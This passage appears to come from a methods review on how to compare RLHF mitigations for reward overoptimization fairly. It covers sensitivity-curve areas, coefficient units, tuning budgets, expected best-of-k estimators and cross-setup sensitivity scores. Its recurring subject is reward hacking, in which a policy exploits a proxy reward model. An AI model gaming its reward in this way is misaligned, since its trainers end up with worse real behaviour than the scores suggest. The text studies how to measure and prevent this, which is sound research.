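The shared ends also distort the mean. On a logarithmic axis, both curves run from a low level on the left to a higher one on the right. Multiplying one method's coefficient by a constant shifts its curve sideways, which changes the area under it by the length of the shift times the difference between the two levels. In Laidlaw and colleagues' sweep, that difference is 7.2 points. The χ² peak is three grid steps to the left of the KL peak, so the shift alone would give χ² a lead of about 21.6 points summed over the grid, compared with its actual lead of 19.1.

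The whole lead of χ² in mean gold reward can therefore come from the units of the two coefficients. Lining up the peaks and averaging over the same relative errors, from 10 times too small to about 30 times too large, gives 15.5 for KL and 15.1 for χ². This small reversal is within the noise, since several weak settings have standard deviations close to 3. Including the collapse at weak settings in the average also hides the advantage of χ² at strong settings.

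Reporting the square root of a coefficient halves the width and the area on a logarithmic axis, so the 100-fold range in which the χ² penalty beat the starting model would become 10-fold. The mean, the worst value and the percentiles stay the same because they depend only on the list of gold rewards.

The width of a sensitivity curve can depend on how the penalty is written. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory penalises the square root of the χ² divergence, while their RLHF code penalises the divergence itself. With ideal optimisation, both objectives select from the same family of models, those with the highest proxy reward for a given divergence, but they do so at different coefficients. The coefficients that produce a model with a divergence of 1 and a model with a divergence of 100 are ten times further apart under the plain penalty than under the square-root one. Both versions are legitimate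 designs, so a comparison of their widths would mostly reflect the choice of formula.

### Why reinforcement learning papers use the area

The area under a curve is a standard measure in reinforcement learning, where the curve usually plots reward against training time. Adkins and colleagues call it the natural choice for an agent that learns while it works. Patterson and colleagues explain that if a robot earns reward from its first day, its owner cares about the total reward it collects while learning, which is the area under the curve. A method that learns slowly therefore loses some reward for its owner, even if it performs well by the end.

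RLHF rarely works like this. People don't normally use the model at step 200 of a 3,000-step run, so nobody benefits from its gold reward at that point. Patterson and colleagues distinguish between online returns, which an agent earns while learning, and offline returns, which come from freezing the agent and testing it. Gold reward at a checkpoint is an offline return. The area under the gold reward curve therefore represents the average result for someone who stops training at a random step. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a method tolerates bad stopping, as long as the area isn't interpreted as reward received during training.

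They also describe narrower summaries, some of which fit RLHF better. One is the average over the last 10% of the curve, which captures where a method settles. Another is the worst result after learning has finished, which matters in cases such as medical treatment or landing a helicopter, where a good average doesn't make up for a disaster. A third counts how often performance dips below an acceptable level after first reaching it. Counting can begin only after three consecutive results above the level, so that one lucky measurement isn't mistaken for success. With the starting model's performance as the level, this count would show whether a long RLHF run stays better than the model it started from.

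With many measures available, an author can look for the one that favours the new method. Patterson and colleagues advise against this. They suggest exploring several measures early, deciding which one matters, and then running the final comparison on new or additional environments.

### What RLHF papers compute instead

No RLHF paper appears to have proposed comparing mitigations by the area under the curve or by a worst-case score. Papers that sweep a coefficient usually plot the results, most often as reward against KL divergence, and let the reader judge. If one method's curve lies above the other's at every KL divergence, no single number is needed to rank them.

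*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, set the pattern by training 22 models on a task with a known true reward and measuring reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. It varied the target KL for PPO (four values from 3 to 12) and β for DPO (four values from 0.05 to 5). DPO achieved higher reward at the same KL, but this doesn't show which method is easier to tune, because a fourfold range of KL targets and a 100-fold range of β aren't comparable.

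Scores that do reduce a curve to a number exist for a neighbouring problem, the evaluation of reward models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, came closest to an area score. They had a model write up to 1,024 answers to each mathematics problem, picked the one that the proxy scored highest, and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* formula to both the gold and the proxy reward. Their "degree of overoptimization" is the area between the two fitted curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

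$$\frac{\int_0^k \lvert f(x) - g(x) \rvert \, dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\, dx},$$

where *f* is gold reward, *g* is proxy reward and *x* is the square root of the KL divergence. A value of 0 means perfect agreement. Across 14 reward models the score was strongly related to how well a language model did after PPO training, with an *r*² above 0.7.

This works as a measure of reward models but not of mitigations, because a method that barely changes the model could have a small gap between proxy and gold reward and still provide no benefit. The division also fails on long reinforcement learning runs. For the early curve above, the area under gold reward falls to zero at *d* = 22.4, where the score becomes infinite, and the area is negative after that. Kim and colleagues avoid this because picking the best of 1,024 answers only reaches about 6 nats, or *d* = 2.4.

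They also warn against treating the score as a target. They designed tests to predict the score with less computation, but the tests that predicted it best were not the best predictors of PPO results. One test had an *r*² close to 0.9 for the degree of overoptimization but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO results.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reduces a curve to numbers. It has a reward model pick the best of *K* answers for every *K* from 1 to 32, and reports both the highest true score on the curve and the score at *K* = 32. These correspond to the best and last checkpoints of a training run. Together they show whether the score has fallen from its peak by *K* = 32, but not how long it stayed near that peak.

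Even a score for reward models can depend on the KL penalty. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the language model trained on it. A moderate penalty improved the rank correlation between accuracy and quality, but made the most accurate reward model less likely to produce the best language model. When the penalty was too large, the correlation also fell.

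*Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window throughout training. It also tracks a "regret gap" that grows when proxy reward rises faster than true reward, relative to the first tenth of training. Both measures are useful for detecting overoptimization in a single run, but they don't summarise a sweep.

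Work on balancing several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, comes closest to providing a full set of summary scores. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) sweeps the weights a user might give each goal and reports the average and worst reward over the sweep, along with the hypervolume. With two goals, each model's rewards place it at a point on a plane, and the hypervolume is the area covered by the rectangles that stretch from a fixed reference point to each model.

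The hypervolume has the same problem of an arbitrary zero. Suppose method A scores 1 on both goals, and method B scores 2 on one and 0.4 on the other. With the reference point at (0, 0), A has the larger hypervolume, 1.0 to 0.8. Moving the point to (−1, −1) puts B ahead, 4.2 to 4.0. The paper places the point just below the lowest score of any method on each goal, so adding a third, very bad method could reverse the order of the other two.

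### Fixing the range in advance

The simplest fix is to choose the range before seeing any results and to justify it by what users do. Published values of β provide some evidence of this for the ordinary KL penalty, and they mostly lie between 0.005 and 0.1. Three of Laidlaw and colleagues' coefficients fall in that range, and the KL penalty's mean gold reward over those three is 15.35. A user who copied a β from the literature would have ended up, on average, about a point below the starting model.

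A new mitigation has no such history. Nobody knows which values people would try for χ², and applying the KL range to it would be arbitrary, since equal coefficients don't mean equal penalties. The author therefore has to choose a range, and Patterson and colleagues warn that if a competitor's range is too wide, the competitor looks sensitive only because of unreasonable settings. They still expect choosing a fair range to be easier than choosing a good setting, which seems right, but someone has to check that the range is fair.

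It is better to set ranges by a rule than by judgement, but the rule can affect the results. Ahrabian and colleagues widened their ranges until performance levelled off or its variance became extreme. This protects against missing a peak, but it makes the stopping point depend on how each method fails. The range for a method that degrades slowly will include many mediocre settings before performance levels off, while the range for one that collapses at once may include only a few very bad ones. The resulting percentiles partly reflect that difference.

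### Matching methods by KL divergence

Another fix is to summarise each method's gold reward over the same range of KL divergence, rather than over the same coefficient values. This means choosing coefficients for each method that produce that range.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) matched methods in this way. It compared ordinary rewards with a transformed version that flattens out once an answer is good enough, and used a heuristic to predict the final KL each coefficient would produce. For helpfulness, it used eight coefficients for each type of reward, from 0.088 to 0.285 for ordinary rewards and from 0.020 to 0.140 for transformed ones.

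Comparing methods by their raw coefficients can be misleading. To cover much the same range of KL, the ordinary rewards needed a threefold range of coefficients and the transformed rewards a sevenfold one. A single conversion factor would not correct for this, because the ordinary rewards needed 4.3 times the coefficient at the weak end and only 2.0 times at the strong end. Any width in units of the coefficient would therefore have favoured the transformed rewards before anyone measured quality.

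Matching by KL removes the problem of units, but it has three weaknesses:

**Equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization.** Gao and colleagues warn that some changes to a model add KL without affecting reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter its behaviour a great deal. For example, BSPO keeps a model to answers the starting model might have written. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), it avoided overoptimization at KL divergences larger than those at which ordinary KL penalties had failed. Comparing the two only over the range where the KL-penalty baseline is safe would leave out most of BSPO's advantage, but a wider range would consist mostly of the baseline's failures.

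**Authors don't always measure the same KL.** *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) proposes DAR, a method that penalises distance from a blend of the starting model and the current one. In its β sweeps, DAR gets more reward at lower KL on all three datasets. But for DAR, the horizontal axis shows the distance that the method penalises. Because that distance is measured partly from the current model, it is probably smaller than the distance from the starting model, which could explain part of DAR's lead.

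**KL doesn't always increase.** Computing the area under a sensitivity curve requires one gold reward for each point on the horizontal axis. In some of Raychev and colleagues' runs, KL divergence fell between checkpoints, so the same KL can correspond to two different gold ratings. They present their plots against KL as descriptive, not as a validated KL budget.

A summary over realised KL also has a practical drawback, because it describes the models a method can produce but not how hard it is to get the one you want. Sensitivity curves are meant to show that difficulty.

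### Regret against the best setting

A third fix is to measure each method against its own peak. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, did this for the learning rate in ordinary language model training. They trained small models at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and calculated how much worse the final loss was, on average, than at the best rate. They call this average learning rate sensitivity. They capped each run's final loss at that of an untrained model so that one failed run couldn't dominate the average.

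Translated to gold reward, the score is

$$S = G^* - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(G_i,\, G_0).$$

Subtracting from the peak is useful because it separates how good a method can be from how much a user loses by missing the best setting, and a paper can report both. But the cap at $G_0$ has a different effect in RLHF. Wortsman and colleagues' cap applies only to disastrous runs, because an untrained language model produces gibberish. The starting model in RLHF is already decent, and falling below it is the failure that a mitigation should prevent.

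In Laidlaw and colleagues' sweep, the cap reverses the ranking of the two penalties. Without it, the average regret over the nine coefficients is 1.48 for χ² and 3.48 for KL. With it, the averages are 0.39 and 0.37, so KL looks marginally less sensitive. Both versions are defensible, because the capped one suits a user who would notice a bad model and go back to the starting one, and the uncapped one suits a user who would deploy the bad model.

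Regret also favours methods with low peaks, which contributes to the near-tie. The KL penalty never gained more than 0.44 points over the starting model, while χ² gained up to 0.57, so the KL penalty's maximum possible regret under the cap was smaller. A method that does nothing has zero regret. Regret can therefore be interpreted only alongside the peak, so the summary needs two numbers.

Regret also depends on the choice of range. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that their score loses its meaning if a change to the training method alters what the learning rate does. When one variant's best learning rate was off-centre, they computed the score over two ranges and reported the lower score. This correction is sensible, and it is equivalent to aligning the χ² and KL peaks. Over the aligned coefficients, the uncapped regret is 1.9 for χ² and 1.3 for KL, which reverses their order over the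 original nine coefficients. However, the correction scores every method as if its range were well placed, and a user who doesn't know where the peak is won't have such a range.

A summary of a single curve also can't show whether the best setting moves between setups, and their experiments show why that matters. They tested µParam, a technique that keeps the best learning rate the same as a model grows wider. It didn't flatten the curve, so its sensitivity score didn't improve. But they observe that a flatter curve isn't important in practice if the best setting stays the same, because one can find it on a small model and reuse it. A narrow peak in β would be just as harmless if it stayed in place from one setup to the next. Testing that requires curves from several setups, which Adkins and colleagues compare in their sensitivity score.

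## How much tuning should each method get?

A peak result depends on how many settings the author tried. More trials can turn up a better setting for later users of the method, but they also give the author more chances of a lucky run that others shouldn't expect to repeat. An author who tries 24 settings for a new method and five for the baseline may therefore report a lead even if the two methods are equally good.

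### Luck in the best trial

Suppose every setting in a search is equally good, and each run's gold reward is the true value plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of *n* runs then exceeds the true value by

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx,$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below *x*. For three runs the integral is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85.

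| Trials | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of the best result, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.95 |

One row of results in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* looks a lot like this. With Qwen2.5 1.5B and 2.3 million preference pairs, the Dr.GRPO baseline won 95.3% of comparisons. The six SignCert-PO runs, one for each value of its own setting, won between 94.3% and 96.9%, in no clear order. Their average is 95.5% and their standard deviation is 1.0 points. The best run beats that average by 1.4 points, and luck alone would give about 1.3. So the best run leads the baseline by 1.6 points, while the average run leads by 0.2. (The baseline's β also came from a search, so its 95.3% may contain some luck too.)

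Luck matters less when some settings really are better than others. With Pythia 1B and the smallest preference dataset, the averages for the six SignCert-PO settings ranged from 20.3% to 60.0%, and the second-best setting reached 53.4%. Noise could explain which of the top two or three settings came first, but it can't explain most of that range.

Picking the best run also helps the noisier method more. In that same setup, the final win rate had a standard deviation across seeds of 5.4 points for Dr.GRPO and 2.0 for SignCert-PO. Picking the best single run from six equally good settings would inflate Dr.GRPO's win rate by 6.8 points and SignCert-PO's by 2.5. Reporting the best run can therefore favor the baseline if its runs are declining past their peak and end at very different win rates.

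The remedy is to use the search only to choose a setting, then train that setting again with fresh seeds and report only the new runs. Luck in the new runs didn't affect the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of what the setting achieves. With six settings and three fresh seeds, this takes nine runs instead of six. The final test also needs fresh prompts, as it does after choosing a checkpoint.

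The SignCert-PO team did neither and instead selected every method's settings by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. The 60.0% they report for Pythia 1B is the highest of six three-seed averages. Selecting the highest matters little for a 39-point lead, but it matters more for the 2.9-point lead over the starting model with Qwen2.5 3B on AlpacaFarm. With the standard deviation of 3.4 points there, choosing the best of six equally good three-seed averages would add about 2.5 points.

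None of this is a problem for someone who trains six models and keeps the best one. A lucky seed produces a model that really is better, except for whatever part of its measured advantage is measurement error. Fresh seeds are for estimating what someone else will get from the same setting.

### What four studies spent

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced the method of that name, lists the values searched for each method it compares. Three studies from earlier sections do the same. The table counts only settings specific to each method, such as β, not shared ones such as the learning rate. AdvPO, a mitigation not covered earlier, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from a single reward model's score.

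| Study | Baseline | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| SignCert-PO experiments, smaller models | Dr.GRPO: 6 | SignCert-PO: 6, AdvPO: 4, BSPO: 3, ensemble: none listed |
| SignCert-PO experiments, larger models | Dr.GRPO: 1 | As above |
| Ackermann and colleagues, TL;DR, Pythia 1B | KL penalty: 6 | Resets: 5 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | KL penalty: 4 | Resets: 4 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, AlpacaFarm, 0.5B and 1.5B | KL penalty: 5 | Gradient regularization: 3, resets: 3 |
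| Ackermann and colleagues, AlpacaFarm, 3B | KL penalty: 2 | Gradient regularization: 1, resets: 3 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | DPO: 5 | LN-DPO: 6, SimPO: 24 |
| Meng and colleagues | DPO: 3 | SimPO: 12 |

The SignCert-PO grids seem to give each method the same number of settings for the smaller models, but for the larger models they give the mitigation six times as many as the baseline. The team says it lacked the compute to sweep β for the larger models.

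Even the six-to-six comparison is uncertain, because SignCert-PO keeps the KL penalty and so also needs a β. The paper gives one β per model for both methods and doesn't say whether SignCert-PO had a separate search. If it reused the baseline's β, it had six trials at a penalty tuned for the baseline. If the team searched both settings together, SignCert-PO had up to 36 trials.

Ackermann and colleagues gave the KL penalty more trials than gradient regularization at every model size. They also tried three learning rates for each method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their lists of the values they tried may be incomplete, though, because their appendix gives 0.03 as the best gradient regularization strength from the main search at that size, but lists only 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

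Ahrabian and colleagues tested 24 combinations for SimPO because it has two settings and they tried every pair of values. That was almost five times as many trials as DPO got, so the near-tie between their peak results is slightly less favorable to SimPO than it seems. The comparison at the 75th percentile doesn't have this problem, because a percentile stabilizes as trials are added, while a maximum tends to keep rising.

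Some mitigations also include the baseline as a special case, which a count of trials doesn't reflect. SignCert-PO with its threshold at zero is Dr.GRPO, so a search that includes low thresholds shouldn't lose to Dr.GRPO by much. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, SignCert-PO's win rate fell steadily from 66.0% with 10% of answers below the threshold to 53.6% with 50% below it, while Dr.GRPO scored 66.9%. The tie in the main results is therefore between Dr.GRPO and SignCert-PO at the lowest threshold in the grid.

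### Four rules for equal treatment

Giving every method the same number of trials is an easy rule to state and check, but it favours methods with a single setting. Six trials cover one setting tolerably, but for a method with two settings they allow only two values of one and three of the other. The rule also favours slow methods, because a slow run counts the same as a fast one.

In *Show Your Work*, a paper on how to report experiments in language processing, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) add that an equal tuning budget favours familiar methods. Years of experience may have narrowed the range that people search for a popular model, and nobody can measure how much that experience helps. The KL penalty ought to benefit from its familiarity, although published values of its coefficient β still differ by a factor of 20.

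**The same compute.** Here the expensive methods pay for their slower runs. The SignCert-PO experiments report the time per training step for Pythia 1B on eight GPUs, which is enough to work out what each search cost for one seed of 2,000 steps:

| | Seconds per step | Settings tried | Hours for the search | Runs that fit in 25.1 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 7.54 | 6 | 25.1 | 6 |
| SignCert-PO | 7.47 | 6 | 24.9 | 6 |
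| AdvPO | 10.93 | 4 | 24.3 | 4 |
| BSPO | 9.92 | 3 | 16.5 | 4 |

By this measure the budgets were close to equal, and only BSPO was one run short. But the team found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO and wrote its own, so the step times may partly reflect that code rather than the methods themselves. Under an equal-compute rule, a method with a slow implementation gets fewer trials.

The ensemble's steps took 7.48 seconds, no longer than the baseline's, with three small reward models in place of one large one. Full-sized members would need more memory. All the members also have to be trained, but only once, because every trial can reuse them.

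Gradient regularization also adds little training time. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments, it raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. Resets need many more steps, so this rule would allow them fewer trials.

Searching over the stopping point only requires scoring extra checkpoints, yet it improved Dr.GRPO with Pythia 1B by 34.8 points. If a comparison measures tuning by the number of runs but reports only final checkpoints, it therefore leaves out the form of baseline tuning that takes the least compute and may help the most.

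Giving each method **the same number of tuned settings** stops a complicated method from gaining through its extra settings. DPO has one setting of its own, while SimPO has β and a margin, so SimPO would have to fix one of them. Fixing the margin could shrink SimPO's lead over DPO. When Meng and colleagues set it to zero, the length-corrected lead on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 6.4 points to 1.7 with the base version of Mistral 7B, and from 5.3 to 4.1 with the instruction-tuned version.

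One objection is that the margin is part of the method, and users are free to tune it. The rule also rewards authors who choose some settings before the official search begins. For example, gradient regularization has a strength and a step size for comparing gradients, but Ackermann and colleagues fixed the step size based on initial experiments, so it isn't counted.

**Running every method at its defaults** takes no tuning and resembles what many users do. It favours the method whose defaults come from the most similar task, usually the new one, because its authors picked the defaults on the benchmarks in their own paper. Ahrabian and colleagues criticise a lopsided version that they call common, in which authors tune the new method by grid search and leave the baseline at fixed settings.

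Default settings can be badly wrong. In their mathematics experiments, Ackermann and colleagues reused β and the gradient regularization strength from RLHF without tuning either. With rule-based rewards, their 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 44.2% accuracy with a KL penalty, 52.1% without one and 56.2% with gradient regularization. Because setting β to zero removes the KL penalty, a search that included very small values of β would have raised the KL penalty's result to about 52% and cut gradient regularization's lead from 12 points to about 4.

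SimPO would also be hard to run with one default setting. Meng and colleagues recommend a margin between 0.5 and 1.5, but their best values in four setups ranged from 0.3 to 1.6, which were the smallest and largest values they tried.

Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes a comparison fair. Instead, they suggest considering which method had the larger budget. If the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials wouldn't change the conclusion. If the other method wins, its lead could come from the method, the budget or both. On this reasoning, gradient regularization's lead on AlpacaFarm holds up, provided the listed grids are roughly complete. The cause of SignCert-PO's lead on the larger models remains unclear, because the baseline had only one trial.

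### The expected best of *k* trials

Dodge and colleagues' own proposal is to stop choosing a single budget and report the result for every budget up to the one used. Suppose an author has tried *B* random settings and sorted the results from $v_1$, the lowest, to $v_B$. If someone draws *k* of these results at random, the chance that all of them are no higher than $v_i$ is $(i/B)^k$. Subtracting the same chance for $v_{i-1}$ gives the probability that $v_i$ is the best of the draw, so the expected best result is

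$$E_k = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \left[ \left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^k \right].$$

At *k* = 1 this is the plain average, and it rises towards the peak as *k* grows. Computing it needs no extra training, because the author already has the results of the search.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for any *k* above 1. The formula can draw the same result twice, which wastes a trial. Their unbiased version averages the best result over every possible set of *k* different trials:

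$$U_k = \sum_{i=k}^{B} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{B}{k}}\, v_i.$$

The correction can matter a lot in a small search. Take an invented method A whose three trials gave 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and a method B whose trials gave 0.10, 0.40 and 1.00:

| Trials (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original formula | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| B, original formula | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| A, unbiased formula | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
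| B, unbiased formula | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Method A is better for someone with one trial, and method B is better for someone with three. At two trials, which method wins depends on the formula. The unbiased formula is the better choice here because nobody would deliberately run the same setting twice.

Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations based on real results for two document classifiers. With 25 trials of each, the original formula put the wrong classifier ahead for budgets of 20 to 25. They also tested the usual error bars for such curves, which are made by resampling the trials. By *k* = 20, with 50 trials to resample, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

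This is a serious limit for RLHF, because the curve is informative only for budgets well below the number of trials, and most mitigation papers have only three to six trials. With six trials, the unbiased estimate at *k* = 6 is just the best result observed, including any effect of luck.

Dodge and colleagues' main example compares two classifiers that sort film reviews into five grades, using 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had higher expected accuracy with budgets below about 10 trials, and a small neural network did better with larger ones. Their best accuracies were 39.8% and 40.5%, respectively.

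Comparing methods by tuning time instead of number of trials can change which one looks better. One trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the network on a graphics card, so all 50 trials of logistic regression took as long as two trials of the network. The network needed 16 trials, or more than ten minutes, to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%. With five minutes for tuning, logistic regression is the better choice, even though the network does better when each method gets 50 trials.

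The same calculation works on Laidlaw and colleagues' sweep of nine coefficients, where the χ² and KL penalties nearly tied at the peak. These are unbiased estimates of the gold reward for someone who draws *k* of the nine at random. The starting model scores 16.37.

| Coefficients tried | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² penalty | 15.46 | 16.76 | 16.89 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty | 13.33 | 16.17 | 16.70 | 16.81 |
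| Lead of χ² | 2.13 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The advantage of χ² is large with one trial and mostly gone by six. With three trials, the average user of the KL penalty still ends up with a model worse than the starting model. These numbers are for a user who picks at random from the whole range.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent random draws. Many researchers instead search by hand, picking each setting after seeing the last result. The formula doesn't describe this kind of search, which Dodge and colleagues call the least reproducible.

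### Do leads shrink when authors tune the baseline?

Meng and colleagues suspect that earlier papers on preference optimization underrated careful tuning and so may have reported unnecessarily weak baselines. For every method, they searched four learning rates as well as the method's own settings, and they found that many variants of DPO had no advantage over DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for length, the later methods IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO scored below DPO in all four setups. Another, R-DPO, beat DPO in three, by 0.5 to 2.3 points.

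The evidence is indirect because they don't show the same comparison with an untuned DPO. They were also promoting a competitor to all these methods, and a few of the variants did beat DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

The same scrutiny applies to SimPO's own lead over DPO, which was 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Counting learning rates, SimPO was tuned over 48 combinations of settings and DPO over 12. Luck probably explains little of the lead. The benchmark has 805 questions, so sampling error is about 1.5 points, and picking the best of 48 results instead of the best of 12 adds roughly 0.6 standard deviations, or one point, by chance. The finer search may also have produced a real gain by finding better settings for SimPO, and DPO might have gained in the same way, since its grid had only three values of β.

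Further evidence comes from text classification, where training runs take much less compute. Dodge and colleagues revisited a 2018 comparison of four models on SciTail, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated how many random trials each model would need to match its published accuracy. The estimates ranged from 2 for a simple word-overlap baseline to 20 for DGEM, the model introduced in the original paper.

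With a large tuning budget, every model scored well above its published score. The three neural models, including DGEM, then scored about the same, and which one led depended on the budget. The original paper had concluded that DGEM was the best. It didn't report how any of the models were tuned, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose the search ranges themselves, and other ranges might have given different numbers.

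Papers commonly left out such details at the time. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing. They found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched. When a paper omitted this information, readers couldn't tell whether its method was better or had just been tuned more.

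## What if the coefficient must be chosen without seeing gold reward?

Most developers have no gold model, only a proxy reward, perhaps a β from another project, and money for a few hundred human comparisons. That many comparisons is enough to notice a collapse but not to fine-tune a coefficient. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. The best χ² and KL models in Laidlaw and colleagues' sweep had median win rates of 52.8% and 51.5%, and reliably telling them apart would take about 12,000 comparisons per model.

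Training curves may not help either. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Mistral-7B models trained on preference pairs at different settings had similar training curves and similar validation results on the same kind of data. But their scores on MT-Bench, a separate test of conversation, varied sharply, and some fell below the starting model's.

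A developer who can't see gold reward carries β over from another project or sets it by a rule. Even researchers who have a gold model sometimes do this. The SignCert-PO paper, for example, used an untuned β of 0.01 for Qwen2.5 3B on both summarization and instruction following. With that value, ordinary RLHF greatly improved the model's summaries but made it worse at following instructions.

### A score for settings that have to travel

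Adkins and colleagues built a measure for this situation. They call an algorithm sensitive if it needs separate tuning in each environment to perform well, and insensitive if one fixed setting performs well everywhere. The calculation has three steps.

The first puts environments on a common scale, because a good score in one simulator can be orders of magnitude larger than a good score in another. Let $p_e(h)$ be the average performance of setting *h* in environment *e*. Adkins and colleagues pool the results of all algorithms and settings in that environment, find the 5th and 95th percentiles, and compute

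$$S_e(h) = \frac{p_e(h) - p_e^{5\%}}{p_e^{95\%} - p_e^{5\%}}.$$

The second step finds the best setting in each environment separately and averages those best scores. This is the tuned score. The third averages each setting over all *m* environments and takes the highest average, which is the fixed score. Sensitivity is the difference:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e \max_h S_e(h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{m}\sum_e S_e(h).$$

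A method that does badly everywhere can have a sensitivity of zero, so Adkins and colleagues plot sensitivity on the horizontal axis and tuned score on the vertical axis, with a reference algorithm in the middle. They also draw a diagonal line through the reference, along which both rise by equal amounts. Sensitivity is the tuned score minus the fixed score, so every method on that line has the same fixed score as the reference. Methods above the line have higher fixed scores, which makes them better for someone who must use one setting everywhere, though a method below the line can still have a higher tuned score.

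They tested plain PPO and six variants, each using a different common trick for rescaling inputs, value targets or advantages. They ran each version with 625 combinations of four settings in five simulated robot environments, repeating each combination 200 times per environment. The total was over 4.3 million runs.

No trick clearly improved both measures. The three that rescale advantages raised the tuned score but also raised sensitivity. For one of them, the tuned score rose more than sensitivity. For the other two, sensitivity rose more, which puts them below the diagonal, meaning their best fixed setting did worse than plain PPO's. Both came from work on DreamerV3, whose tricks were supposed to make tuning easier. Comparing only peak scores would favor these two over plain PPO, even for users who must choose one fixed setting and would get worse results with them.

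These are simulated control tasks in which an agent learns from scratch, with no starting model to drift away from and no learned reward to exploit. The result is not evidence about any RLHF mitigation, though the scoring method can be applied to them. Adkins and colleagues warn that the score depends on which environments are included, and that someone could make an algorithm look insensitive by adding easy ones. When they dropped each of their five environments in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO.

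They also count how many settings a user must retune in each environment to reach 95% of the tuned score. For some variants, retuning three of the four settings was enough. The same count in RLHF would show whether retuning β is enough or whether the learning rate must be retuned too.

### Three coefficients, two setups

Here is an invented example with gold reward already on a common scale.

| β | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
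|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, first setup | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Method A, second setup | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Method B, both setups | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Method A has the higher peak score, 1.0 against 0.9, but Method B scores higher at a fixed coefficient, 0.9 against 0.6. Method A averages 0.6 over the two setups at each of its three coefficients, so its fixed score is 0.6 and its sensitivity is 0.4. Method B scores 0.9 in both setups at β = 0.03, so its sensitivity is zero.

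Even 0.6 overstates A's performance, because it assumes a coefficient chosen with both setups in view. A developer who tunes A in the first setup and uses the winning β in the second gets 0.2, compared with 0.9 for B. When the coefficient is borrowed from elsewhere, this carried-over score is a more accurate measure. It is computed by choosing the coefficient on all the setups but one, applying it to the one left out, and averaging the results over every choice of left-out setup.

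A hypothetical method C scores 0.1, 1.0 and 0.1 in both setups. Its narrow peak is at the same coefficient in both, so its sensitivity is zero and it beats A and B at a fixed coefficient. Yet anyone who saw only one of its curves would call it the most fragile of the three. A sweep in one setup, however fine, can't distinguish C from a method whose peak moves between setups.

C does require the user to copy β in the right units. If the next project's reward model spreads its scores three times as widely, a β of 0.03 acts like 0.01 did before, and C drops to 0.1.

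### Does the best coefficient move?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* swept β over the same six values for two models and selected 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Copying the value from one model to the other would have put β off by a factor of ten.

The true optimum may have moved much less than the best tested value did, because the grid has nothing between 0.01 and 0.1. If each curve has a single peak, the best β lies between 0.005 and 0.1 for Pythia and between 0.01 and 0.2 for Qwen, so 0.04 could be the best value for both. Pythia also trained for 2,000 steps and Qwen for 500. Each model had its own reward model with its own spread of scores, so some of the shift may only reflect a difference in reward scale.

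Direct training on preference pairs provides clearer evidence. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces win rates from an earlier study that trained with DPO on two kinds of data: low-gap pairs, in which the preferred answer is only slightly better than the rejected one, and high-gap pairs, in which it is much better.

| β | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap pairs | 43.0% | 37.0% | 33.0% |
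| High-gap pairs | 7.0% | 28.0% | 31.0% |

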